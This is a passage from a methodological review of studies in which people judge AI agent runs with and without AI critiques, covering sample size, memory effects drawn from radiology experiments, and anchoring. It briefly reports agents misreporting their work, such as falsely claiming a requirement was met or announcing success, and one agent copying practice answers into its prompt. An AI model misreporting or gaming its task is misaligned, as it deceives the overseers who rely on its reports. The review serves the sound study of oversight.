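| All correct verdicts | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |

The redesign's whole gain came from two correct answers that participants had wrongly rejected with the step list. *Information Needs in Code Review* describes a planned study of agent-written code whose main measure is the rate at which reviewers approve incorrect changes, because overall accuracy can hide that rate. By that measure, the step list and the redesign tied, with 11 missed errors each.

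A tie in 24 verdicts is weak evidence that the interfaces are equally good. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report an overall gain of 0.18 in Hedges' g (the difference divided by a standard deviation, corrected for small samples), with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 0.94. In percentage points, that is a loss of roughly 12 to a gain of roughly 22. The results are therefore consistent both with a redesign that does moderate harm and with one that would be well worth adopting.

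Pairing makes the comparison more precise, but 48 pairs are still far too few to detect a small gain. At these accuracies, the difference between two unpaired sets of 48 verdicts would have a standard error of about 9 points. If the two verdicts in a pair had a correlation of 0.46, as in the code-review data above, the standard error would fall to 6.5 points, and the study would still reliably detect only gains of about 18 points or more. Detecting a true gain of four points would take about 900 pairs, nearly twenty times as many as the study had. For the rate of catching errors, where only half the verdicts count, the confidence interval would extend about 21 points to either side. These calculations are optimistic because they leave out any variation in the redesign's effect from one run to another.

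The researchers point out that the difference between the two interfaces may also have been small because participants could use a web browser without restriction, and many did the task themselves. A larger sample would not remove this effect. People who check an agent's work in daily life would often make less effort, and several participants said so.

The rise in confidence from 3.6 to 4.8 among people who missed an error should also be interpreted cautiously. The effect size is 0.85, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88, but the comparison loses the benefit of pairing because it includes only verdicts that missed an error. The 11 misses under one interface may involve different people and runs from the 11 under the other. If the redesign helped hesitant people catch errors but distracted some confident ones, the average confidence of those who missed an error would rise even if nobody became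 more confident. The simpler explanation, that the redesign reassured people, is still plausible. The researchers followed the agent's own account when they wrote the redesign's annotations by hand, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met received a green tick.

The same problem affects the result on speed. Participants who caught an error took 230 seconds on average with the redesign and 271 with the step list, but the interval for this effect includes zero. *HANSEL* also began with a selected group, the 88 attempts that ended in a correct answer, and estimated a saving of 43 seconds. The estimate was 45 seconds across all 112 attempts, where selection can't be a factor. Its accuracy result resembles that of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. Participants finished with the correct answer in 46 of 56 attempts with the new tool and 42 of 56 without it, a difference of 7 percentage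 points with a standard error of nearly 8.

### Treating the runs as a fixed set

Conclusions about new runs require an analysis that treats the runs as a sample, but all three of the main studies treat only the people as a sample. Zhao and colleagues state that each participant contributes one difference to their test. Yan and colleagues report a Wilcoxon statistic of 3.92, which is too high for a test across ten runs, where the maximum is 2.80. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' effect sizes are also consistent with the spread between people's average scores.

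These analyses address whether other people would show the same gains on the same runs. To see how strong a conclusion the runs could support, a researcher can apply Zhao and colleagues' sign-flipping test to the runs instead of the people, using one average difference per run.

| Study | People | Runs | Readings of each run per interface | Smallest possible p, with people as the sample | Smallest possible p, with runs as the sample |
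|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 20 | 10 | about 10 | 0.000002 | 0.002 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0.008 | 0.125 |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 | 8 | 6 | 0.0005 | 0.008 |
| *HANSEL* | 14 | 8 | about 7 | 0.0001 | 0.008 |

With four runs, the test can't reach the 5% threshold even if AgentGUI is faster on all of them. Zhao and colleagues recorded two runs of each task so that no comparison would depend on one odd recording. This was sensible, but two runs per task are too few to show how much the gain varies between runs. All four runs came from one agent working on two tasks.

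Yan and colleagues' accuracy result is more likely to hold for new runs. Their gain of 19 points would remain significant in a t-test across the ten runs as long as its standard deviation from run to run was below 27 points. With ten answers per display, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of up to about 15 points, so the result could still be significant with a fair amount of real variation between runs. The researchers plot the accuracy for each question, so this would be easy to check.

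The separate terms for each run in the *HANSEL* model don't solve this problem. They account for differences in difficulty among the eight runs, but the model still assumes that the tool saves the same amount of time on every run. If it saves two minutes on some and nothing on others, the stated standard error of about 10 seconds is too small for predicting the saving on new runs. A model that lets the saving vary between runs would give a more realistic standard error, although eight runs are few for estimating that variation.

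*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied a related problem, using court cases as the sample instead. The defendant in each case had not responded, and a reviewer had to check whether the claim met a list of requirements. The study compared review with and without an AI assistant on the same 204 cases, averaged the results over the requirements in each case, and tested the differences across cases. Accuracy rose by 5.3 points with the assistant, a highly significant difference. The reported p-value implies a standard error of roughly 1.4 points, small enough to detect the kind of gain that could not be detected with 12 people and eight runs. Because the test treats only the cases as a sample, it has the reverse weakness of making no separate allowance for how reviewers differ in their use of the assistant.

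### Runs that take hours to read

The readings in these studies were short. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants needed just under four minutes per verdict, and the *HANSEL* researchers set a limit of five. Zhao and colleagues' participants spent longest, at about 22 minutes per run in AgentGUI and 35 in the dashboard. (Three of the four runs had taken the agent less than 25 minutes.)

People who use agents for research report much longer reading times. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 researchers and engineers whose agents worked for anything from a few minutes to more than 19 hours. Most participants needed at least an hour to make sense of a typical run, and some needed two hours or more. In one overnight run described in the paper, the agent went through more than 120 papers, ran 46 experiments and wrote 166 reports. It also adopted a scoring rule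 that discarded partially correct answers, and someone who missed that choice could easily misread the findings.

Suh and colleagues then tested their own interface with 14 researchers and two long runs. Each participant reviewed one run in Atlas, which lays out the agent's decisions as a tree, and the other in an ordinary workspace with a chat and files. Suh and colleagues balanced which interface went with which run. Participants reported that Atlas made the agent's decisions clearer and the work less demanding, but the study had no reference answers to check whether they had understood the runs correctly. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants were confident in some of their wrong verdicts, so feeling that a run is clear is poor evidence of understanding it correctly. With only two runs, the study also provides almost no evidence of how the benefit would vary across other runs.

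None of these studies scored people's verdicts on runs that take hours to read, and the reading time largely explains why. If each of the eight runs in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study had taken 90 minutes to judge, the 12 participants would have needed 144 hours in total. At the same rate, the 900 pairs of verdicts needed to detect a four-point gain would take 2,700 hours, not counting the time to prepare reference answers.

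Recordings can keep conditions equal in more realistic sessions. In *Task-State Governance* (2026), participants supervised what looked like a live agent operating a set of apps, but the researchers were replaying the same recorded steps, events and errors under both interfaces. A replay takes as long to watch as the original run unless the researchers cut it. Yan and colleagues used excerpts, which take less time to read but may omit evidence a judge needs. In the travel-planning run described earlier, for example, an excerpt that began after step 73 would not show where the lodging price went wrong.

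## Can one judge rule on the same episode twice without the first verdict shaping the second?

Repeat reading needs fewer runs than split assignment for the same precision, but only if nothing a judge retains from the first reading affects the second. Most of the evidence on this comes from radiology, where researchers often show doctors the same images twice to compare displays or test software.

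### What a judge may retain

Suppose a judge in the 40-run study reads run 17 with a critique in which the AI points out that a change at step 31 makes the program ignore failed payments. A month later, the judge rereads run 17 with only the raw log. The judge may recognise the run, remember rejecting it, remember that something is wrong at step 31, or remember the critique itself. The judge can have any of these memories without the others, and each distorts the results in a different way.

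| What the judge retains | Accuracy at the second reading | Time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The episode ("I have seen this one") | Little direct effect | Somewhat shorter | Perhaps higher |
| The earlier verdict | Same as before, right or wrong | Shorter | Higher |
| The location of the flaw | Higher | Much shorter | Higher |
| The assistance | Higher if the critique was right, lower if it was misleading | Shorter | Closer to the level with the critique |

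Recognizing the episode probably biases the comparison least. A judge who has seen a run before may skim it the second time, but should skim about as much under either condition. If half the judges start with the critique and half with the raw log, most of the effect cancels out.

Varying the order of the conditions does not cancel the effect of judges remembering their first verdict. Suppose judges are right 70% of the time with the raw log and 80% with the critique, but repeat their first verdict in a fifth of second readings. Judges who start with the raw log will score 78% with the critique, and judges who start with the critique will score 72% with the raw log. Both groups will show a gain from the critique of 8 points instead of 10.

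Remembering the flaw's location or the assistance biases the comparison most when the assisted reading comes first. The raw-log reading should measure what a judge can find alone, but a judge who has read the critique already knows about the flaw at step 31. In the reverse order, the judge remembers only what they found unaided, which the critique would often have pointed out anyway. Suppose the critique raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, and judges who see it first keep half of that benefit when they read the raw log. They will score 75% on the raw log, so the critique will appear to add only 5 points, while judges who start with the raw log will show the full 10-point gain. If half the judges follow each order, the average gain is 7.5 points, so balancing the order halves the bias but does not remove it. In a crossover trial, this is called differential carryover. The same memory can also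 make the critique appear to save less time than it does, because judges who remember step 31 go straight to it in the raw log.

### Three designs for 227 radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment built around this problem. The researchers asked 227 professional radiologists to judge chest X-rays from past patients under four conditions: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, the X-ray with an AI model's predictions, or all three together. The AI predictions were probabilities for each of several abnormalities. The radiologists gave their own probabilities and recommended whether to treat or follow up. For reference answers, the researchers averaged the probabilities from five chest specialists and counted an abnormality as present if the average was above 50%.

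Each radiologist took part in one of three designs.

| | Radiologists | Readings each | Patients | Protection against memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design 1 | 159 | 60 | 15 different patients per condition | No patient appears twice |
| Design 2 | 33 | 240 | The same 60 patients under all four conditions | At least two weeks between sessions |
| Design 3 | 35 | 100 | The same 50 patients without AI, then with it | AI predictions appear only at the second reading |

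Design 1 randomised the order of the conditions, and the radiologists finished all 15 patients in one condition before starting the next. This design was enough to compare average performance. But the researchers also wanted to know how a radiologist combines the AI's prediction with their own opinion, which is easiest to see when the same person judges the same patient with and without the AI.

Design 2 provided those pairs. In each of four sessions, a radiologist read all 60 patients' cases, 15 under each condition, and each patient moved to a different condition for the next session. This took months, so the researchers worked with a Vietnamese hospital group that could guarantee its staff's continued participation. Design 3 was a precaution in case two weeks was too short. Radiologists read each case first without the AI and then with it, so they could not remember the AI's prediction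 during the first reading. But because the AI always came second, any benefit from rereading a case would count as a benefit of the AI.

To test the washout in Design 2, Agarwal and colleagues measured how far the radiologists' probabilities were from the AI's. Across the whole experiment, seeing the AI's prediction reduced the average gap from about 0.21 to 0.17. If radiologists remembered earlier predictions, the gap in session 2 should have been smaller for patients whose predictions they had seen in session 1, but it was not.

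This is good evidence that a two-week wait can work, but it covers only the first two sessions and only memory of the assistance. The radiologists might still have remembered their own verdicts, or where on an X-ray they had seen something suspicious. A list of probabilities is also much harder to remember than a sentence that names a faulty step. The paper's session-by-session estimates have standard errors of 0.006 to 0.008, so a remaining effect of 0.01, a quarter of the immediate one, would have been hard to detect.

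The researchers found no evidence that order affected diagnostic quality. On average, the AI did not bring radiologists closer to the reference answers, although it was more accurate than 78% of them, and its effect did not differ detectably between designs with and without repeated patients. That similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because memory tends to shrink a difference between conditions and this one was already about zero. Radiologists' shift toward the AI's predictions is a better test because it was large, and it too was statistically similar across the designs.

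Agarwal and colleagues also repeated the analysis using only each radiologist's first condition in Designs 1 and 2, which no earlier condition could have influenced. The AI reduced the gap by the same 0.040, but the standard error rose from 0.003 to 0.013.

Session order greatly affected speed. In Design 2, radiologists spent about 80 seconds less per patient in session 4 than in session 1, whereas the AI's predictions slowed them by only about 6 seconds. A design that always put the AI second could easily have made it look like a large time-saver, which is why the researchers left Design 3 out of their time analysis. They attribute the speed-up to familiarity with the software, but by session 4 the radiologists had also seen every patient three times before. Because the later sessions included no new patients, they can't show how much of the speed-up came from practice and how much from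 memory.

### How well doctors remember cases

Radiologists are often poor at recognising images they have recently read. In *The "memory effect" for repeated radiologic observations* (Ryan, Haygood and colleagues, 2011), 24 experienced radiologists at two centres looked at chest X-rays and judged the position of a central line, a tube placed in a large vein. At a second viewing soon afterwards, half the images were new, and the radiologists rated on a six-point scale how sure they were that each one had appeared before. Radiologists at one centre marked an average of 2.5 of the 20 repeated images as definitely seen before, and those at the other marked 4.9. Random rating would put about 3.3 in each category. The radiologists were better at recognising images with more striking incidental abnormalities.

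Fink, Römer and colleagues (2026), in *Radiologists’ memory as a data protection risk*, found somewhat better recognition. Their main analysis covers 33 radiologists who each read ten chest X-rays without knowing that a memory test would follow. After a median of 35 hours, the radiologists saw six of the same patients mixed with six new ones. They said they remembered 50% of the repeated patients and 20% of the new ones. A standard correction for guessing puts genuine recognition at about 37%. The test used a later X-ray of each repeated patient, so identical images might have been easier to recognise. The radiologists could also pick out the patient's invented name or position in the first session in only 5 of the 99 correct recognitions.

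People often fail to recognise images even after trying to memorise them. In *Radiologists remember mountains better than radiographs, or do they?*, Evans, Marom and colleagues (2016) showed 12 radiologists 72 chest X-rays for three seconds each and told them to memorise the images. Tested immediately on a mixture of old and new X-rays, the radiologists were right 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With everyday scenes such as beaches and cityscapes, they were right 85% of the time. People with no medical training did about as well on the scenes but scored only 55% on the X-rays, so expertise helps people remember images from their own field. In a second experiment, 11 radiologists memorised bone X-rays and forest scenes. After an average of 50 days, they recognised neither better than chance.

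Experts also could not predict which images people would remember. Three chest specialists sorted Evans and colleagues' X-rays by how easy they would be to recognise, and all three agreed on 71% of them. But the radiologists who took the recognition test were right on 68% of the "easy" images, 67% of the "medium" ones and 61% of the "difficult" ones, and there was no significant relationship between predicted difficulty and accuracy. The specialists had mostly expected images with abnormalities to be memorable, which fits Ryan and colleagues' result but not Evans and colleagues'. Removing the runs that look memorable may therefore not reliably prevent judges from recognising repeated ones.

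Brunyé, Konold and colleagues (2023), in *Do physicians remember cases?*, measured how pathology residents worked instead of asking what they remembered. The 48 residents examined digital slides of breast biopsies, then returned 9 to 39 months later to examine ten slides, five of which they had seen before. A slide that was old for some residents was new for others, so the comparison does not depend on which slides were easier. Reading time, confidence and perceived difficulty did not differ significantly between old and new slides, even for residents who returned after only 9 to 14 months. Nine months therefore seems long enough for slides like these, although with 240 readings of repeated slides the study could have missed a small effect. The study doesn't show whether two months would have been enough, and accuracy was not among the three outcomes.

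### Influence without recognition

Evans and colleagues' delayed test does not show that a 50-day wait makes repeat reading safe, because a recognition test measures only what Haygood and Evans (2018), in *Memory Effects and Experimental Design*, call episodic memory, the conscious recollection of a particular event or item. They distinguish it from semantic memory, which holds general knowledge. A judge who has forgotten run 17 may still have learned from it that this agent mishandles failed payments, and may check for that first. Someone who answers "no" to a recognition question may also be unsure. In Ryan and colleagues' experiment, radiologists correctly identified more of the repeated images at lower levels of confidence.

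Haygood, Ryan and colleagues (2012), in *Image recognition and consistency of response*, looked for a link between recognising an image and judging it consistently, in what appears to be the same experiment. Their 24 radiologists judged the position of the central line again after one to three days. They were slightly less consistent on the images they recognised, though the relationship was not significant, whereas repeating remembered answers should have made them more consistent. Haygood and colleagues conclude that recognition does not noticeably affect the second interpretation.

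That is some reassurance against the simplest worry, that people recognise a case and repeat their old answer. It is no evidence about whether the first verdict also influenced answers on unrecognised images, because an equal influence on every image would leave no difference between the recognised and unrecognised ones. The two groups may also contain different kinds of images. An X-ray with an odd central line could be both easy to recognise and hard to judge consistently, which would hide an effect of memory.

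Brunyé and colleagues compared old slides with new ones, and Agarwal and colleagues compared patients with and without an earlier AI prediction. Both comparisons avoid this problem because they don't require anyone to notice that a case is familiar. An oversight study could use either method.

### Are agent runs easier to remember than X-rays?

None of these memory experiments used agent logs, and the agent studies that avoided showing a judge the same run twice could not measure memory of it. Any estimate of how long a judge remembers a run is therefore extrapolated from other material.

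Judges probably remember runs for longer than radiologists remember X-rays, for several reasons. Haygood and Evans compare 85% recognition for a mixture of scenes with 67% when every picture was a forest, so judges would probably recognize forty runs on unrelated tasks more easily than forty attempts at similar bug fixes. Judges also spend far longer on each run than a radiologist spends on an X-ray. Finally, Evans and colleagues cite studies in which programmers, like chess masters, remembered meaningful material from their field better than novices did, but lost the advantage when researchers rearranged it at random. An engineer who has worked out why a fix failed has a similar advantage with that run.

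Ordinary work also helps radiologists forget the cases they have read. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' first experiment read about 140 chest X-rays a week, so they would see around 280 more in a two-week washout. A developer hired to judge 40 agent runs, by contrast, may not read another agent log before the second session.

On the other hand, people generally remember pictures better than words, and long logs contain many steps that look alike. A failure does not necessarily make a story more memorable. In *How Malpractice and Error Cases Influence Information Recall in General Practice Residents*, 89 trainee doctors read case descriptions and later wrote down what they remembered. Those whose cases included a medical error recalled 13.1% of the information, compared with 12.9% for neutral cases and 11.4% for cases involving malpractice.

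For oversight, though, what matters is whether a judge remembers the detail that decides the verdict, not how much they recall in total. A judge may forget 87% of run 17 and still remember the failed payments. A judge who noticed Zhao and colleagues' agent copying practice answers into its prompt could probably describe that months later, without remembering anything else in the log. Sound runs have no such detail to remember, so memory may raise the rate at which judges catch defects more than the rate at which they accept good work. This is another reason to report the two rates separately.

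### How long to wait, and what to put in between

Waiting periods between readings in radiology are based more on custom than on measurement. Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, reviewed 110 experiments and identified 68 in which memory could have biased the results. Of these, 46 reported a gap between readings, ranging from one day to two years, with a median of 14 days. The review also cites research with non-medical pictures in which recognition dropped sharply over the first month, but people could remember the pictures they still recognized then for a year. If memory of agent runs fades similarly, extending the wait from two weeks to six should help more than extending it from six weeks to six months, and no practical wait will make judges forget the few most memorable runs.

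A long gap between two judgments doesn't make up for giving every judge the conditions in the same order. In *Bringing light to the reading room*, four neuroradiologists looked for bleeding on scans in a bright room and then, more than six months later, in a dim one. The researchers chose that gap because of Ryan and colleagues' experiment. But every radiologist used the bright room first, so any change in their skill or habits over those months could look like an effect of the lighting.

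Participants also drop out of long studies. In *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, by Kiraly, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), six radiologists in the United States or six in Japan each read 627 chest scans with and without AI. Every radiologist read half the scans with AI first and switched after a month. Two American radiologists became unavailable partway through, and the researchers had to replace them while making sure that the same person did both readings of any one scan. In an oversight study, the model that writes the critiques may also change during the washout, so researchers should generate and save all the critiques before the first session.

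Including new episodes, or fillers, in the second session makes the wait between sessions more useful. In *Implementing the Melanocytic Pathology Assessment Tool and Hierarchy for Diagnosis*, participants received 18 old cases and 10 new ones after a break of 12 to 24 months. A judge who knows that some episodes are new cannot assume that every vague feeling of familiarity is correct. Fillers also supply the comparison missing from Agarwal and colleagues' later sessions. If judges speed up equally on old and new episodes, the cause is practice, but if they speed up more on old ones, it is probably memory. When one judge's fillers are another judge's repeats, as in Brunyé and colleagues' study, the fillers also provide ordinary first readings that the study can use.

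A researcher can make a run harder to recognise by renaming the files, customers and variables, shifting the dates, and presenting the runs in a new order. Haygood and Evans describe an experiment with photographs of doors in which recognition fell from 85% to 65% after the researchers removed distinctive details such as a decorative handle. The disguise will be incomplete, because the events of the run stay the same. The radiologists in Fink and colleagues' study recognised many patients even from a different X-ray. Renaming also has to be consistent across the log, the code and the tests, or it will introduce a new defect. Since one version may be slightly easier to read than the other, each should appear equally often under each condition.

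Researchers can also ask judges what they remember, but only after their last verdict, because asking reveals that runs are repeating. They need to ask about the fillers as well. Fink and colleagues' radiologists claimed to remember 50% of repeated patients but also 20% of new ones, so the 50% figure alone would have made their memory look much stronger than it was. Separate questions about the earlier verdict, the flaw and the critique are more informative than a single question about familiarity.

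Discarding every run that a judge recognises would upset the balance that makes the comparison fair, because those runs are likely to be unusual and different judges will recognise different ones. A second analysis without them is still a useful check on how much they affect the result.

### Reading again under the same condition

A re-reading control arm shows how verdicts change when the oversight condition stays the same. Some judges read the raw log both times, and others read the log with the critique both times, with the same washout between readings as the judges who switch conditions. Invented results for the 40-run study illustrate this.

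| First reading | Second reading | Accuracy, first | Accuracy, second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log | Raw log | 70% | 73% |
| Critique | Raw log | 80% | 77% |
| Raw log | Critique | 70% | 83% |
| Critique | Critique | 80% | 83% |

Judges who read the raw log twice gain 3 points, which must come from practice or memory. Judges who read the raw log second are right 77% of the time if they saw the critique first and 73% if they saw the raw log first, so 4 points of the critique's benefit carry over despite the washout. If a study used only the two mixed orders (critique then raw log, and raw log then critique), average accuracy would be 81.5% with the critique and 73.5% without it. This apparent gain of 8 points is 2 less than the true 10, because the leftover benefit raises accuracy in half of the raw-log readings.

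In *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists scored the same 160 mammograms twice, about seven weeks apart, from a first impression. Their average AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen cancer image receives a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, was 0.73 in the first round and 0.72 in the second, so having seen the images before did not help them overall. This may not hold for judges who spend an hour reading a log, because they have more to remember. The correlation between the radiologists' individual AUCs in the two rounds was only 0.62. Individual judges can therefore do noticeably better or worse the second time even when the task has not changed, and a study without a control arm could mistake such shifts for differences in how judges respond to a critique.

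Agarwal and colleagues' Design 2 had a partial control arm. Some patients had no AI prediction in either of the first two sessions, and others had one only in session 1. The test for leftover influence relied on this difference.

A control arm in a small study can detect only large leakage from the first reading into the second. With 40 runs and one judge per run in each row of the table, the difference between the two sets of second raw-log readings would have a standard error of about 9 points. Reliably detecting the leftover 4 points would take about 1,700 runs. Reading time may be more sensitive, because a judge who remembers where the flaw is could finish in ten minutes instead of an hour.

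Split assignment avoids memory of the episode, but in the earlier variance example it needed 30 more runs, and so 60 more readings, to match the precision of repeat reading. If a run takes 90 minutes to judge, the extra readings take 90 hours, plus the time to prepare the additional reference answers. That would be reasonable where qualified judges are easy to find. A researcher with only one or two such judges can at least have them finish every raw-log reading before they see any critique, as in Design 3, though the critique will then always have the advantage of coming second.

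## What happens when the judge rules first without assistance and then with it?

In same-sitting reading, the judge gives two verdicts on each run before moving on to the next. The first is based on the log alone, and the second comes after a critique or a debate between two AI models. The judge rates their confidence in each verdict. Researchers who study advice call this procedure the Judge-Advisor System. In the version in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants also had to identify the features the AI had highlighted, to show that they had read its advice.

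This design can save a lot of reading time. If a log takes 90 minutes to read and a critique takes ten, a judge can give both verdicts on 40 runs in about 67 hours. Reading every log twice would take about 127 hours, plus a washout period between readings.

Researchers can also use the first, unassisted verdicts to calculate how well judges would do if they combined their own judgement with the AI's in the best possible way, as *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) points out. The judges' actual second verdicts may fall well short of that.

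### A second look can help by itself

As in Agarwal and colleagues' third design, any benefit from looking at a run again counts as a benefit of the assistance. Knowing that a critique is coming may also affect the first verdict. Some judges will read less carefully because they expect a second chance, which makes the critique look more useful than it is, while others may try harder because they want to beat the AI.

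Radiologists have long known about this problem. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a study of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, the reading with software always came second. The researchers acknowledged that people might do better on images they had just seen, but expected little bias because the radiologists read quickly. That argument is weaker for a judge who has spent an hour and a half on a log. In a newer study, *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, six radiologists read chest X-rays without software and then with it, and the researchers note that they did not control statistically for repeated exposure or reading order.

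The remedy is a control group whose judges give both verdicts without a critique. It is like the control group for repeat reading, but without the washout. Some invented results show how it works.

| | First verdict correct | Second verdict correct | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique after the first verdict | 60% | 72% | 12 points |
| Second look without a critique | 60% | 65% | 5 points |

Judges gain 12 − 5 = 7 points more from looking again with a critique than they would from looking again unaided.

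This control makes the study much larger. Suppose that 16% of verdicts change from wrong to right with the critique and 4% from right to wrong, compared with 8% and 3% without it. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting the raw gain of 12 points would take about 100 readings, while detecting the 7-point difference between the groups would take about 470 in each group.

The control group also has to recheck its answers. Judges who see only a button to confirm their answer will mostly press it, and the researcher will then credit the critique with gains that come from rereading. The researcher should ask the control judges to keep checking for about as long as the others spend with the critique. Alternatively, a program can decide at random, after each first verdict, whether the judge gets the critique or a request to look again. Judges then have less reason to save their effort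 for the second verdict, because they may not get the critique.

Even a precise result is hard to interpret without a control in which judges take a second look unassisted. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), had 43 clinicians diagnose written cases using conventional resources, then showed them an AI model's assessment and let them revise their answers. The average score rose from 75% to 82%, with a 95% interval of 4.0 to 9.6 points for the gain. Nobody revised their answers without the AI, so some of the gain may come from considering the case a second time.

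*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) had something close to the missing control. In its second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 difficult two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, participants estimated the probability of each answer, saw GPT-4's answer and gave a new estimate, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final one. They started only slightly above chance and finished with 73% to 74% correct. Ten other people who did the research without seeing any AI answer reached 73%. Research alone may therefore explain nearly all of the improvement, so a before-and-after gain could be a very misleading measure of the AI's effect. This is weak evidence, because the researchers did not assign the ten people at random and their average has a standard error of about 4 points.

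### Sticking to the first verdict or copying the AI

Committing to a verdict could make judges defend it when they should change it, but it could also stop them from copying the AI. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) looked for both effects in *Who Goes First?*, a study of 19 veterinary radiologists who checked the same 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's assessment with each X-ray. The other eight recorded provisional answers first and could revise them after seeing the assessment.

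After seeing the AI's answers, the eight radiologists changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, and they revised only about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's. A researcher with data from this group alone would conclude that the AI had very little influence.

The other group's answers suggest otherwise. Radiologists who saw the AI's assessment from the start marked 71% of the findings it flagged as present, compared with 65% in the final answers of the provisional-answer group. The published counts imply that the provisional-answer group had marked about 61% before seeing any flags. So the flags apparently raised the figure by about ten points when radiologists saw them from the start, and by about four when radiologists saw them after giving a provisional answer. This comparison is rough, because the groups were made up of different radiologists and the 71% and 65% each have a standard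 error of 3 points. The gap between the groups' final answers came mainly from findings that were not critical to the animal's health.

Less copying did not clearly make the radiologists more or less accurate. The two groups were 91% and 90% accurate overall, but only 7% of the findings were present, so marking every finding absent would have scored 93%. Fogliato and colleagues also report accuracy for findings that radiologists usually agree about, where the reference answers are most reliable.

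| | AI visible from the start | Provisional answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

If both differences are real, asking for a provisional answer improves accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. Both are small enough to be due to chance, but the same trade-off would apply to critiques of agent runs. The more reliable the critique, the more accuracy judges lose by refusing to change their minds. But overall accuracy may be the wrong measure if the rare runs on which the critique is wrong are also the dangerous ones.

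Everett and colleagues similarly compared clinicians who answered before seeing the AI's assessment with another 27 who saw it first. Those who saw it first scored 85%, against 82% for those who answered first, and the interval for the difference runs from −1.7 to 7.6 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the assessment first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

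However, the AI may also have anchored on the answers of the clinicians who answered first. These clinicians pasted their answers into the AI system along with the case. In a sample of 29 such cases, the AI's output included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had not seen the clinician's answers. An AI that repeats the first verdict has less to add to the second. Saving all the critiques before the first session, as in repeat reading, also prevents this anchoring.

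People who know little about a subject seem to give up their first verdicts more easily. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, 192 people each answered four difficult questions, then questioned GPT-3.5 and answered again. The probability they gave to the model's preferred answer rose from 53% to 81%. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by always adopting that answer. Recording their own answers first did not stop them from deferring to the model, or help them spot its mistakes well enough to outscore it.

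Confidence in the first answer also matters. In an exploratory analysis of 206 disagreements in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer. Expertise is a less consistent predictor. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites several studies in which people discounted advice far from their own first judgement, but also one in which clinicians moved towards an algorithm's estimate even when they strongly disagreed with it.

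### Changes of mind in both directions

In a same-sitting study, the discordant pairs are the cases where a judge changed their mind. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used these changes to compare two kinds of AI assistance. People judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true, rated their confidence, and judged again after three rounds of discussion. In 448 debate sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. In 448 consultancy sessions, one copy argued for an answer the researchers assigned at random, which was wrong about half the time. The judges could not check the sources.

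The percentages that Rahman and colleagues report allow a count of the sessions in which judges changed their answers.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| First verdict correct | 63.2% | 61.4% |
| Final verdict correct | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 74 sessions | 79 sessions |
| Changed from right to wrong | 43 sessions | 85 sessions |

Debate outperformed consultancy because judges abandoned about half as many correct answers, not because they corrected more mistakes. Final verdicts alone could not have shown this difference. It matters for oversight because a critique that leads judges to abandon correct verdicts needs a different fix from one that fails to correct wrong ones.

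Final accuracy was 10 points higher with debate, but the debate judges also started 1.8 points higher, so the difference in gains is about 8 points. Since both groups got a second look, a second look alone is unlikely to explain this difference. But no group reconsidered the claims without assistance, so it is unclear how much of the debate group's 6.9-point gain came from the arguments.

The groups also differed in ways that favoured debate. All 68 judges did consultancy first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debate sessions, partly for their thoughtful engagement and well-argued reasoning. The groups' first verdicts were similarly accurate, which suggests that the chosen judges did not know much more about the claims. But they may have been better at weighing arguments, and they had more practice. A fairer test would assign judges to debate or consultancy at random.

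When the consultant argued against their first verdict, Rahman and colleagues' judges switched in about 60% of sessions, whereas the veterinary radiologists revised about 5% of their conflicting answers. The radiologists were experts who saw only a flag and a confidence score, while the judges were members of the public who discussed one claim at a time for about 11 minutes. A software engineer who reads a critique of an agent's log is an expert like the radiologists but also gets an argument to check. It is hard to predict which group the engineer would resemble, so a researcher should run a pilot to count how often judges revise their verdicts before settling on this design.

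### When the first verdict is not independent

Judges can also anchor on an AI's answer. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them online, even when those answers were wrong. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Another possible explanation is that the questions AI models get wrong also tend to have misleading material online. A group of ten participants never saw GPT-4's answers, and if their research led them towards the same wrong answers, that would support the second explanation.

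Recchia and colleagues warn that people who know what a model has claimed may be biased before any oversight method begins. This is a particular problem for agent runs, because an agent often ends its log by reporting success. If a judge reads that message before the first verdict, the "unassisted" verdict measures how well people judge a run after the agent has said it succeeded. If reviewers will see this message in practice, the researcher should leave it in. Otherwise, the researcher can hide it until after the first verdict, unless it is part of what the judge must check.

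### A second opinion or a reading aid

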